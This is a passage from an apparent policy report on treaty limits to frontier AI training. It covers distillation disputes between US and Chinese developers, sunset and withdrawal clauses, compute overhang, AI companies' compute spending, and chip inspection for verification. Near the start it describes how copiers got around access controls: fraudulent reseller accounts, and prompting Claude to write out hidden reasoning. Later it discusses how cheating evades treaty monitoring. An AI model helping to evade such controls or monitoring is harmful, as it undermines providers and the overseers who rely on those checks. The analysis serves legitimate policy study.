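The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per hour for an A100 chip, the 32-billion-parameter student in the example above would have cost about $7,000, far below that threshold. The bill's $100 million spending test would also have exempted a small company that copied someone else's model. The clause would mainly have covered expensive students that the leading companies made from their own models.

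Legislators appear to have dropped the distillation clause when they aligned the law with California's. Both laws set a threshold of 10^26 operations, so a distilled model trained with less compute than that falls outside the law, whichever model it was distilled from.

### Limiting access to outputs

The remaining response is to stop would-be copiers from using the teacher model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) shows how difficult that is. The company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it says three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

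The developers reached Claude through services that resell access. One service's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

A cap on each account's use would not have helped much, because sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could exceed. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. Stricter checks burden honest customers too.

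Companies can also make outputs less useful to copy by hiding a model's reasoning, though Anthropic says DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished response. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a technical defence. It describes training on frontier models' reasoning as a routine, low-cost way to give smaller open models specialised skills. None of these defences can protect open-weight models, because users generate the outputs themselves.

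### The dispute between the United States and China

OpenAI made a similar accusation in the same month as Anthropic. It told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, followed in April with a memo on coordinated foreign campaigns. The memo described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to the security association ASIS International.

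In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the German broadcaster DW reported was rivalling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. The administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model by distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that the administration defended open-weight models at the same time, which would let it act against Chinese companies without restricting the models American start-ups use. Within days Beijing accused American companies of training their models on Chinese ones (AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026)).

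In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of distilling American models (Moon 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). On 9 September a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

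The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Anthropic also calls distillation widely used and legitimate, but objects to fraud and to copying a competitor's model. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, supports the claim that the practice is widespread in China and notes that it is not illegal.

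It is less clear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but counts of exchanges can't establish this. The 150,000 exchanges it attributes to DeepSeek amount to less than a fifth of the examples DeepSeek used to train its own student models. The 13 million it attributes to MiniMax could have contributed much more. Anthropic and the competitors it accuses also have a commercial interest in the answer.

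Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports, because copying on a large scale takes advanced chips. The arithmetic supports this argument only for large campaigns. If MiniMax had trained a model with 32 billion active parameters twice on 13 million exchanges of 5,000 tokens each, it would have used about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That much would require approval under MIRI's draft but is only a quarter of the draft's post-training ceiling. Training a student model like DeepSeek's takes a few chips a day or two.

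The dispute between the United States and China over distillation would make a training treaty harder to negotiate. A ceiling on new training would leave American companies with the strongest exempt models, and distillation would be the cheapest way for everyone else to catch up. China's Ministry of Commerce already describes the American complaints as an attempt to monopolise computing power and suppress competition. The Chinese government would see a treaty that banned distillation from exempt models in much the same way, unless Chinese companies could buy access to those models or the treaty also restricted the models' owners.

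## Sunset clauses and conditions for lifting a limit

A government that expects a training limit to favour its rivals, as China's might, will be more willing to sign if it knows how the limit can end. Negotiators can set terms for ending it in four ways.

A sunset clause ends the limit on a set date unless the parties renew it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also end by itself, whereas the 2023 pause letter asked for "at least" six months, which set no end date. A review clause requires the parties to meet at intervals to discuss the limit, which stays in force if they change nothing. A condition for lifting keeps the limit in place until something specific has happened, such as a breakthrough in safety research. A right of withdrawal lets one country leave while the others remain bound.

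The choice between a sunset clause and a review clause matters most when the parties deadlock, because the limit then expires under a sunset clause but continues under a review clause alone.

### Why an end date attracts support and how it can backfire

Under a training limit, countries give up whatever benefits larger models would have brought them, and an end date caps that loss. An end date also suits governments that are unsure how dangerous AI is and expect to know more in a few years.

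Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare. Under a narrow limit, nearly all of this preparation is legal. A company can buy chips, build data centres, collect data and test methods in small runs, then start an enormous run on the day the limit ends. Finke notes that governments might have to restrict the preparations too, which would be harder to enforce. Restricting them would also make the limit much broader.

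Lobbyists can also time their efforts to an end date. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a blog post on past technologies, argues that governments usually extend temporary bans, because the coalition that won the ban still exists and the banned industry has lost money and influence. That argument is weaker here, since AI companies would keep earning money from existing models. Some might lobby for renewal, because the limit protects owners of large exempt models from new competitors. It is hard to predict which side would win, but renewal could depend more on lobbying than on the risk.

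### What earlier treaties say about ending

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked for precedents in treaties on the environment and weapons. The environmental treaties are the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, with its Montreal Protocol. The arms treaties are the Biological Weapons Convention, the Washington Naval Treaty and four on nuclear weapons or defences against them: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

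None of these treaties sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly regulate how a state may leave before then. Several allow withdrawal if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised a country's supreme interests, and states have disagreed about what qualifies. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

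START was to last 15 years and could be extended five years at a time. Its successor, New START, was to last ten years and could be extended by up to five. The United States and Russia agreed to the extension only a month before the deadline. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, any one country could end the agreement for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan eventually did. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002.

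No country has left the ozone agreements. Governments first committed mainly to research and added binding limits two years later, once they knew more. Finke borrows this two-stage approach but would set limits from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

### Four tests for a way out

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement that sets a ceiling on training compute like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Some countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI, and the signatories cannot switch off each other's chips.

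Finke then judges each way of relaxing the ceiling by four tests. Accuracy means that the ceiling rises only when the risk has fallen, even if companies try to game the rule. Sovereignty means that a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. Precedent means that similar terms have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks the tests in that order, from most to least important, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

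| Way of relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
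| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The scores are Finke's own qualitative judgements, and one is inconsistent with the paper's text, where Finke rates precedent for having no condition as low. Even without a condition, a treaty can end if all its parties consent.

A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but is not tied to the risk. A period without incidents is weak evidence that lifting the limit would be safe, since people would have been using only permitted models. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose. Waiting for a single worldwide project would require unusual cooperation, and any country whose participation was essential could keep the limit in force by staying out.

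Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, scores high on accuracy, but it is difficult to turn into a rule. Governments could ask a council of experts to compare the chance of human extinction over 25 years with and without the agreement, but might reject its answer. They could instead require a capable model to withstand every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had lifted a limit after the first test would have lifted it too early.

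Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This gives researchers time to find better tests, but it also lets a reluctant government end the limit by rejecting every proposal. NATO has 32 members, so with China, 33 governments would have to agree. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen subset might be enough.

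### Four months' notice

Under Finke's plan, a country could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. This notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories would want to be free to train larger models before the data centre was finished.

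The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that xAI built its Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years. A four-month notice period would be short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

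The calculation assumes a limit near the size of today's largest runs. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could exceed it in 13 weeks with about 1,000 A100 chips and might not need a new building, so four months could be too long. Good intelligence about chip sales would give the signatories earlier warning. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

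### MIRI's limit without an end date

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but amendments would need the consensus of an executive council. That council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so the limit would stay if the two disagreed.

Scher and colleagues expect the halt could last decades. They think that making a superintelligent AI share human goals is probably a hard technical problem, and that nobody can be confident in advance of solving it. A pause of about five years, the period Finke chose, might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Governments would also need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. If the problems turned out to be easier than expected, leaders could lift the limit sooner.

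Suggested conditions for lifting the limit include a safety research field with a record of success over several years, expert consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. The agreement doesn't make any of these binding, so the limit could remain even after all of them were met if either government objected to lifting it.

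They also consider the objection that a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the safety research itself. They answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to rely on.

Under MIRI's proposal, a country would have to give 12 months' notice to withdraw and, during that year, destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries could still take action against it, by force as a last resort, if it later tried to build superintelligence. MIRI's notice period is meant to prevent a quick return to the race, which Finke's allows.

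MIRI's exit terms would disrupt everyday use of AI, because the clusters a country would lose also run AI for its hospitals and offices. This gives governments a strong reason to stay, but also a reason not to sign. A government determined to build a forbidden model might refuse to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, and mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

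### The jump when a limit ends

A temporary limit could be followed by a sudden increase in the size of training runs. Researchers call the gap between what developers may train and what they could train an overhang. If the limit starts at the size of the largest existing run, and the largest runs would otherwise have kept growing at a steady rate, then

possible jump = (yearly growth)^(years of limit)

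Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Over two years, compute would grow 25-fold at the fivefold rate, 16-fold at the fourfold rate and 36-fold at the sixfold rate.

Such a jump could be worse than steady growth. Developers would skip the intermediate models that safety researchers could have used to test their methods, and society would have less time to adapt to each new level of ability.

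According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this happens only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and they can then largely catch up to where they would have been without it. Catching up fully is unlikely, because developers learn from each run how to do the next. For example, a company would do a run of 10^28 FLOP better if it had already done one of 10^27.

There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up rapidly after a limit is lifted. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* examined several hundred graphs of technical progress and found only one case where an outside event caused a pause and faster growth followed. The land speed record stalled when the Second World War began, while engineers kept improving aircraft engines. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed. But hardly any of the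 other technologies had been banned while their main input kept improving, so the search is only weak evidence about AI.

### Whether chips keep accumulating

The 16- to 25-fold figure depends mainly on assuming that companies keep adding chips while the limit is in force. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs.

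Developers have made up part of the difference by lengthening frontier training runs about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Fivefold growth would then fall to about 3.6-fold. If spending on chips also stopped growing, the only gain would come from improvements in chips' value for money, which has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

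| Assumption | Growth per year | Jump after two years |
|---|---|---|
| The recent trend in the largest runs continues | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |
| Fivefold growth, but runs stop getting longer | 3.6 | 13 |
| Runs grow only as fast as the world's AI chips | 3.3 | 11 |
| The same budget buys better chips | 1.5 | 2 |

Sceptics about overhang argue that a pause would reduce demand for chips, since AI is one of their main markets. A narrow limit would reduce demand much less, because people could still run existing models on as many chips as they like. A limit that protects everyday AI better will therefore leave more chips available for large training runs when it ends.

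A developer could also buy or rent chips that others had been using. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. One company's runs could therefore grow faster than the world's stock of chips for some time.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so construction would slow a company that did not expect a limit to end. But a company that knew a two-year limit would end on schedule could start building on the first day and finish as the limit expired.

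Better methods would add to the total change. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that limiting developers to the compute used for GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it catalogues. If methods kept improving threefold a year, after two years each run would be equivalent to one using nine times the compute with the original methods. Developers could use the better methods in runs below the limit, so this part of the change would come gradually, but the first large run after the limit was lifted would benefit from both better methods and more compute.

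### How accumulating chips strain the agreement itself

More chips also make cheating quicker while the limit is still in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leading country and a rival six months behind it. If the leader stopped, the rival would need 12 months to catch up in secret. If both paused while their compute kept growing fourfold a year, the rival would need only 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

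The leader therefore has less and less time to detect cheating and respond, so monitoring must become more intensive to deter it. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, but at twice the cost it could not begin. These figures use invented values for what each country gains or loses, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. The rise in monitoring costs over time is more credible than the specific figures, and it is a problem for anyone who wants a pause of five years or longer.

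One such plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, they pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it five years later. An interview about the plan, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, says that if the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing capacity added since it began. Each side could hold a switch for disabling the other's new chips, or the new data centres could be in third countries. This safeguard would reduce the reward for breaking the deal, but everyday users would also lose that capacity. It would not affect the chips available if the deal ended as planned.

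### Raising the ceiling in steps

Governments could avoid a sudden jump by raising the ceiling gradually. Finke also envisages a series of increases rather than a single end to the agreement. If regulators tripled the ceiling after two years and every eight months after that, the third increase would come 16 months after the first and allow runs 27 times the original size, slightly more than the 25-fold jump.

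At that pace the ceiling rises about 5.2-fold a year, close to the recent growth of the largest runs. Progress would resume at roughly its old speed but stay about two years behind where it would have been without the limit. Regulators could test the models from each step before allowing the next, and stop raising the ceiling if they found dangerous abilities.

Developers could meanwhile use their spare chips for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that if compute grows fourfold a year, a company that would have spent half its compute on development can start a year late and follow the same path with an eighth, leaving the rest for other work. But a company in a race would probably use the extra chips to go faster unless a rule prevented it, so the benefit depends on keeping some limit after the pause.

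If governments raise the limit in steps, they give up a single end date. Inspectors would have to stay for years after the first increase, and companies would own far more chips than they could legally use in one run. Governments would need to agree on the schedule before the pause began, when none of them knew who would be ahead at the end.

### If the risk is unchanged, or solved early

A simple sunset clause would end a five-year limit on schedule even if researchers still couldn't tell whether a much larger model would be controllable. If the world's computing capacity had kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would by then be about 390 times as large as at the start. Growth may well slow, but even a small fraction of that increase would allow far larger training runs. Finke's plan would let the parties extend the limit by two years if they agreed, while MIRI's draft would keep it in place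 without a new decision.

If researchers solved the safety problem in the second year, a sunset clause might still make the world wait three more years for the benefits of larger models. The parties could all agree to end the limit early, but a government whose companies owned the strongest exempt models might refuse. MIRI's draft has the same weakness, since either the United States or China could block a change indefinitely.

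Some past moratoriums have been lifted, but others may be permanent. Scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) in 1974, replaced the ban with strict guidelines after a conference the following year, and have since relaxed some of those guidelines. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points to bans on human cloning and on altering inheritable genes that governments may never lift. Delay also harms people if advanced AI would have cured their diseases. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers the interests of people alive today, concludes that under many assumptions the best course is to develop advanced AI quickly and pause only briefly before full deployment.

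Lifting a limit too early could be irreversible, whereas lifting it too late postpones benefits that most people could still enjoy afterwards. That favours keeping the limit when the parties disagree, but a government that fears a permanent ban may refuse to sign. Negotiators could compromise by having the ceiling triple automatically, rather than disappear, whenever a scheduled review ends in deadlock. If the risk were unchanged, developers could train a model three times as large, rather than hundreds of times as large. If researchers had solved the problem, no single government could block progress forever. The compromise would still fail if the deadlock lasted, because five increases would raise the ceiling 243-fold.

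## How much of the AI economy a training limit would touch

Governments will want to know what each year of a limit costs before they agree on how long it should last. The fourth premise of the case for a narrow limit is that most of AI's economic value lies in what the limit exempts. This is true of computing, because the largest training runs are a small part of the computing that AI companies pay for. But much of the money invested in AI is a bet on future models. Inspectors would also have to examine the chips that serve customers to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model.

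### How AI companies divide their compute

An AI company uses compute to serve customers and to do research and development (R&D). The final training run, which produces the model the company releases, is only one part of R&D. The company also runs experiments at various scales, uses existing models to generate training data, and trains models it never releases.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of final runs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6 percent of it on final training runs. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

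The totals come from the Chinese companies' financial documents and, for OpenAI, from press reports. The cost of the final runs is a calculation based on estimates of training compute:

cost = training compute ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's rated speed, a share called utilisation, and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the Nvidia H800 chips in their calculation costs about $2.2 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $220 million.

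The results are sensitive to some of these inputs. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent without its video models, one of which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, and the lower range would make final runs more expensive. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

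OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). R&D's share was larger in 2024. The rough division below combines this with spending figures that Epoch AI has compiled for the other companies. The last column is the product of the two before it, which cover somewhat different periods.

| Company | R&D share of compute spending | Final runs' share of R&D compute | Final runs' share of all compute spending |
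|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 50% | 9.6% | about 5% |
| Anthropic | 60% | unknown | unknown |
| MiniMax | 79% | 22.6% | 18% |
| Z.ai | 95% | 12.3% | 12% |

Kumar and Manning assumed in their forecast that 40 percent of the world's AI compute went to training released models in 2025. They did not measure that share, and none of the three companies with known figures is close to it.

Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale give newer and firmer totals for its compute spending. Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that the company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. The prospectus put compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, so the estimate was only about 7 percent too low (Kanchwala, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*). In the first half of 2026 the figure was $8.945 billion, nearly four times as much as in the first half of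 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to R&D, and an estimated third or less went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

If R&D spending was $6 billion over six months and final training runs accounted for a tenth of it, a ban on final runs would have affected about $600 million of spending. Anthropic's revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion.

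### Experiments and the height of the ceiling

A ban with a low ceiling would affect experiments as well as final runs. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. At the prices above, that would buy about 4,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP or 40 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Developers test their methods at several scales before a final run, so many of OpenAI's experiments probably exceed 10^24 FLOP and very few exceed 10^26. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose would therefore forbid a good part of the experiments at leading companies.

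Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, nearly all experiments would stay legal, but a company barred from training a larger model would have less reason to pay for the experiments that prepare for it. The company might cut those experiments, redirect them towards better models below the ceiling, or continue them because it expects the limit to end. Only cuts would cost the chip industry much. In the other two cases, the experiments would keep improving the methods that make a fixed ceiling less protective each year.

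R&D also includes a lot of inference. Models write training data, attempt tasks during reinforcement learning and help researchers with code. A training limit that exempts inference would not cover much of this work, so R&D spending overstates how much the limit would directly affect.

### What existing models could still earn

Selling access to a finished model is already very profitable, excluding the cost of developing the next one. Anthropic spent at most about $3 billion on compute to serve its customers in the first half of 2026, less than a fifth of its revenue. Even a modest cut in R&D would have turned the company's $693 million operating loss for those months into a profit.

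Customers also keep finding more uses for AI after they adopt it. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning that a group of customers was spending about nine times as much as the same customers had a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Over the previous twelve months, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. Most of the world's companies spend far less on AI than these customers, which leaves room for years of growth without a larger model.

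However, those customers received several better models during the year, and the total doesn't show how much of the ninefold growth came from those models and how much came from people learning to use AI.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the third quarter of 2026 as a rough patch for Anthropic, when users disliked some of its new models and OpenAI's were impressive. Anthropic's revenue still rose about 47 percent that quarter, compared with 144 percent the quarter before (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth thus seems to depend partly on being ahead of competitors, though this quarter is only a partial test. A limit that applied to every developer would slow that competition, so a company would be less likely to lose customers to a competitor's larger model.

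A limit in only one country would not protect its companies from foreign competitors. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Foreign developers could then win customers with models that American companies were not allowed to match.

### What investors are paying for

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure. Rijo describes this as spending over the next two decades, which would average $45 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

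Anthropic would still have to honor most of its compute commitments if a treaty stopped it from training larger models. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that a September draft of the company's prospectus showed $518 billion of compute that it largely could not cancel.

If Anthropic used all the computing capacity it has committed to pay for to serve customers, and serving them still cost less than a fifth of revenue, it would need about $245 billion in revenue a year, or 3.6 times its recent pace. It could manage with less if it accepted thinner margins. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover the average annual commitment for about three years. The payments probably won't be spread evenly, but these figures suggest that a sudden limit would be a severe shock rather than cause immediate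 bankruptcy.

Chips that had been used for research could also serve customers. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on charges for a charitable donation programme and on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. A company paying extra for chips probably has few idle ones. About a third of Anthropic's compute serves customers, so even if all other work stopped, it could at most about triple that use before it needed more chips.

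Developers with too many chips can rent them out, as SpaceX has done to Anthropic and Google. But under a limit many developers would have spare chips at the same time, and rents would fall. Chip makers and builders of data centres would be hit harder than developers, because they depend on orders for more capacity. Their investors are already nervous. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which provide computing for AI, fell more than 30 percent in October as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue.

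Investors in AI developers also expect those companies to keep improving their models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as a plan to have AI speed up AI research, with a warning that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. The filing is a prospectus, which has to describe risks, so the warning is not a forecast that the business would fail, but it is plausible while competitors are free to train. Models that run on a personal computer match the abilities of frontier models in less than a year. Epoch AI notes that this makes it hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability.

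Under a worldwide limit, the strongest existing models would stop improving while open-weight models approached them. Their owners would have to lower prices, and customers would get the gains. Investors could lose large sums on a company even if its models were more useful to the world than ever. The fourth premise is about AI's value to the whole economy, so it could hold even if the limit destroyed much of the value of AI companies. Governments would still have to worry about lenders and pension funds that had put money into data centres, because large losses there could spread to people who have nothing to do with AI.

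### How much cheaper AI would become under a limit

People who use existing abilities would benefit from falling costs even if no larger model ever appeared. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For some scores, the cost fell much faster. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

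Some of the causes would continue under a ceiling. Chips' value for money has been improving about 1.5-fold a year, and this could go on unless governments also restricted research on chips, as MIRI proposes. Better training methods help too, because they let a smaller model reach the same ability. If the training compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, and developers divide compute between model size and training text in the standard efficient way, the model shrinks by the square root of three, or about 1.7-fold. It then costs that much less to run. Together the two causes give

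1.5 × 1.7 ≈ 2.6

so costs could fall roughly 2.6-fold a year from better chips and smaller models alone.

The remaining factor of five has several causes. Developers teach models to reason in fewer tokens, distil large models into small ones, write faster software and cut their profit margins. They also release new models, trained with more compute, that solve in one attempt what older ones solved in many. A ceiling would directly end only this last source of savings, but it might weaken others. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, Anthropic gave up about $600 million of revenue through contractual discounts and price cuts that came with new model versions. Fewer new versions might mean fewer price cuts, although competition from open-weight models would push prices down.

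A task that costs $100 today would cost about 5 cents in three years if costs fell 13-fold a year, and about $6 if they fell 2.6-fold a year. Even the slower fall would bring AI to many people who can't afford it now.

The price of abilities that only the largest exempt models have would probably fall more slowly. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need training methods 100 times as efficient to build a permitted replacement for a model that took 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, this would take just over four years. Distillation could bring some of those abilities to smaller models much sooner, so a government that banned distillation to slow the spread of dangerous skills would also make ordinary AI more expensive.

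### What it means to say a pause costs little

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they don't estimate them. Any estimate depends on whether one compares the world under the limit with today's world or with what would have happened without the limit.

An example with invented numbers shows how people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the cost of a limit. Suppose that AI is worth $500 billion a year to its users, and that this value would grow 60 percent a year with new models and 30 percent a year with only existing ones. After three years, AI would be worth $2.05 trillion a year without the limit and $1.1 trillion with it, which is still more than double its value today. Supporters could truthfully say that the limit had taken nothing away from anyone, while opponents could say that it had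 cost the economy nearly half of what AI would have provided.

Economists could narrow the disagreement by studying how much more customers pay for a new model when last year's version is still available. That premium roughly measures what a year of progress is worth to them. It leaves out uses that nobody has thought of yet, which might be the most valuable, and harms that a slower pace might avoid, such as job losses.

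The fourth premise therefore holds for today's economy, but becomes less certain the longer a limit lasts. In the first year, companies would still be learning to use the models they already had. After ten years, the benefits lost to the limit might be much larger than anything measured in today's economic accounts.

### Inspecting chips that serve customers

A treaty needs a way to verify that no forbidden run has taken place, and verification affects even people who never train anything. Under MIRI's draft, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Governments would track new chips from the few companies that make them.

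Under such a rule, nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two ordinary servers. A university, a bank, or a hospital group that runs a model on its own machines to keep patients' records in the building could easily own more than that. These organisations would have to move their chips to a monitored facility, turn their own server room into one, or rent capacity from someone else. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 49 percent a year, the same capacity will cost about $150,000 in 2028, and the rule will apply to increasingly small buyers.

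Scher and colleagues considered covering only new chips, which will soon far outnumber old ones. They rejected this because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They also think voluntary registration would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Most of the chips under inspection would be doing permitted work for organisations that don't train frontier models. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's explorer, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, probably less than half of the world's AI compute.

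Customers who use a model over the internet might not notice the inspectors. The data centre's owner would bear the cost of admitting them, and would worry about trade secrets and customers' data. Scher and colleagues also concede that a government could abuse central control of AI infrastructure. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control among several countries as safeguards, and argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

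Destroying the chips would make inspection much easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models, but this would leave inspectors very little time to notice a violation. At 40 percent of rated speed, 1 percent of the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 40 hours. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to catch such a run, so inspectors would need to be present all the time or use monitoring equipment.

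MIRI's draft begins with continuous physical access. Meanwhile, the parties would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, which could allow more kinds of use with fewer inspections. Checking chips remotely is not yet reliable, partly because an owner could decline to install the necessary update.

### Telling inference from training

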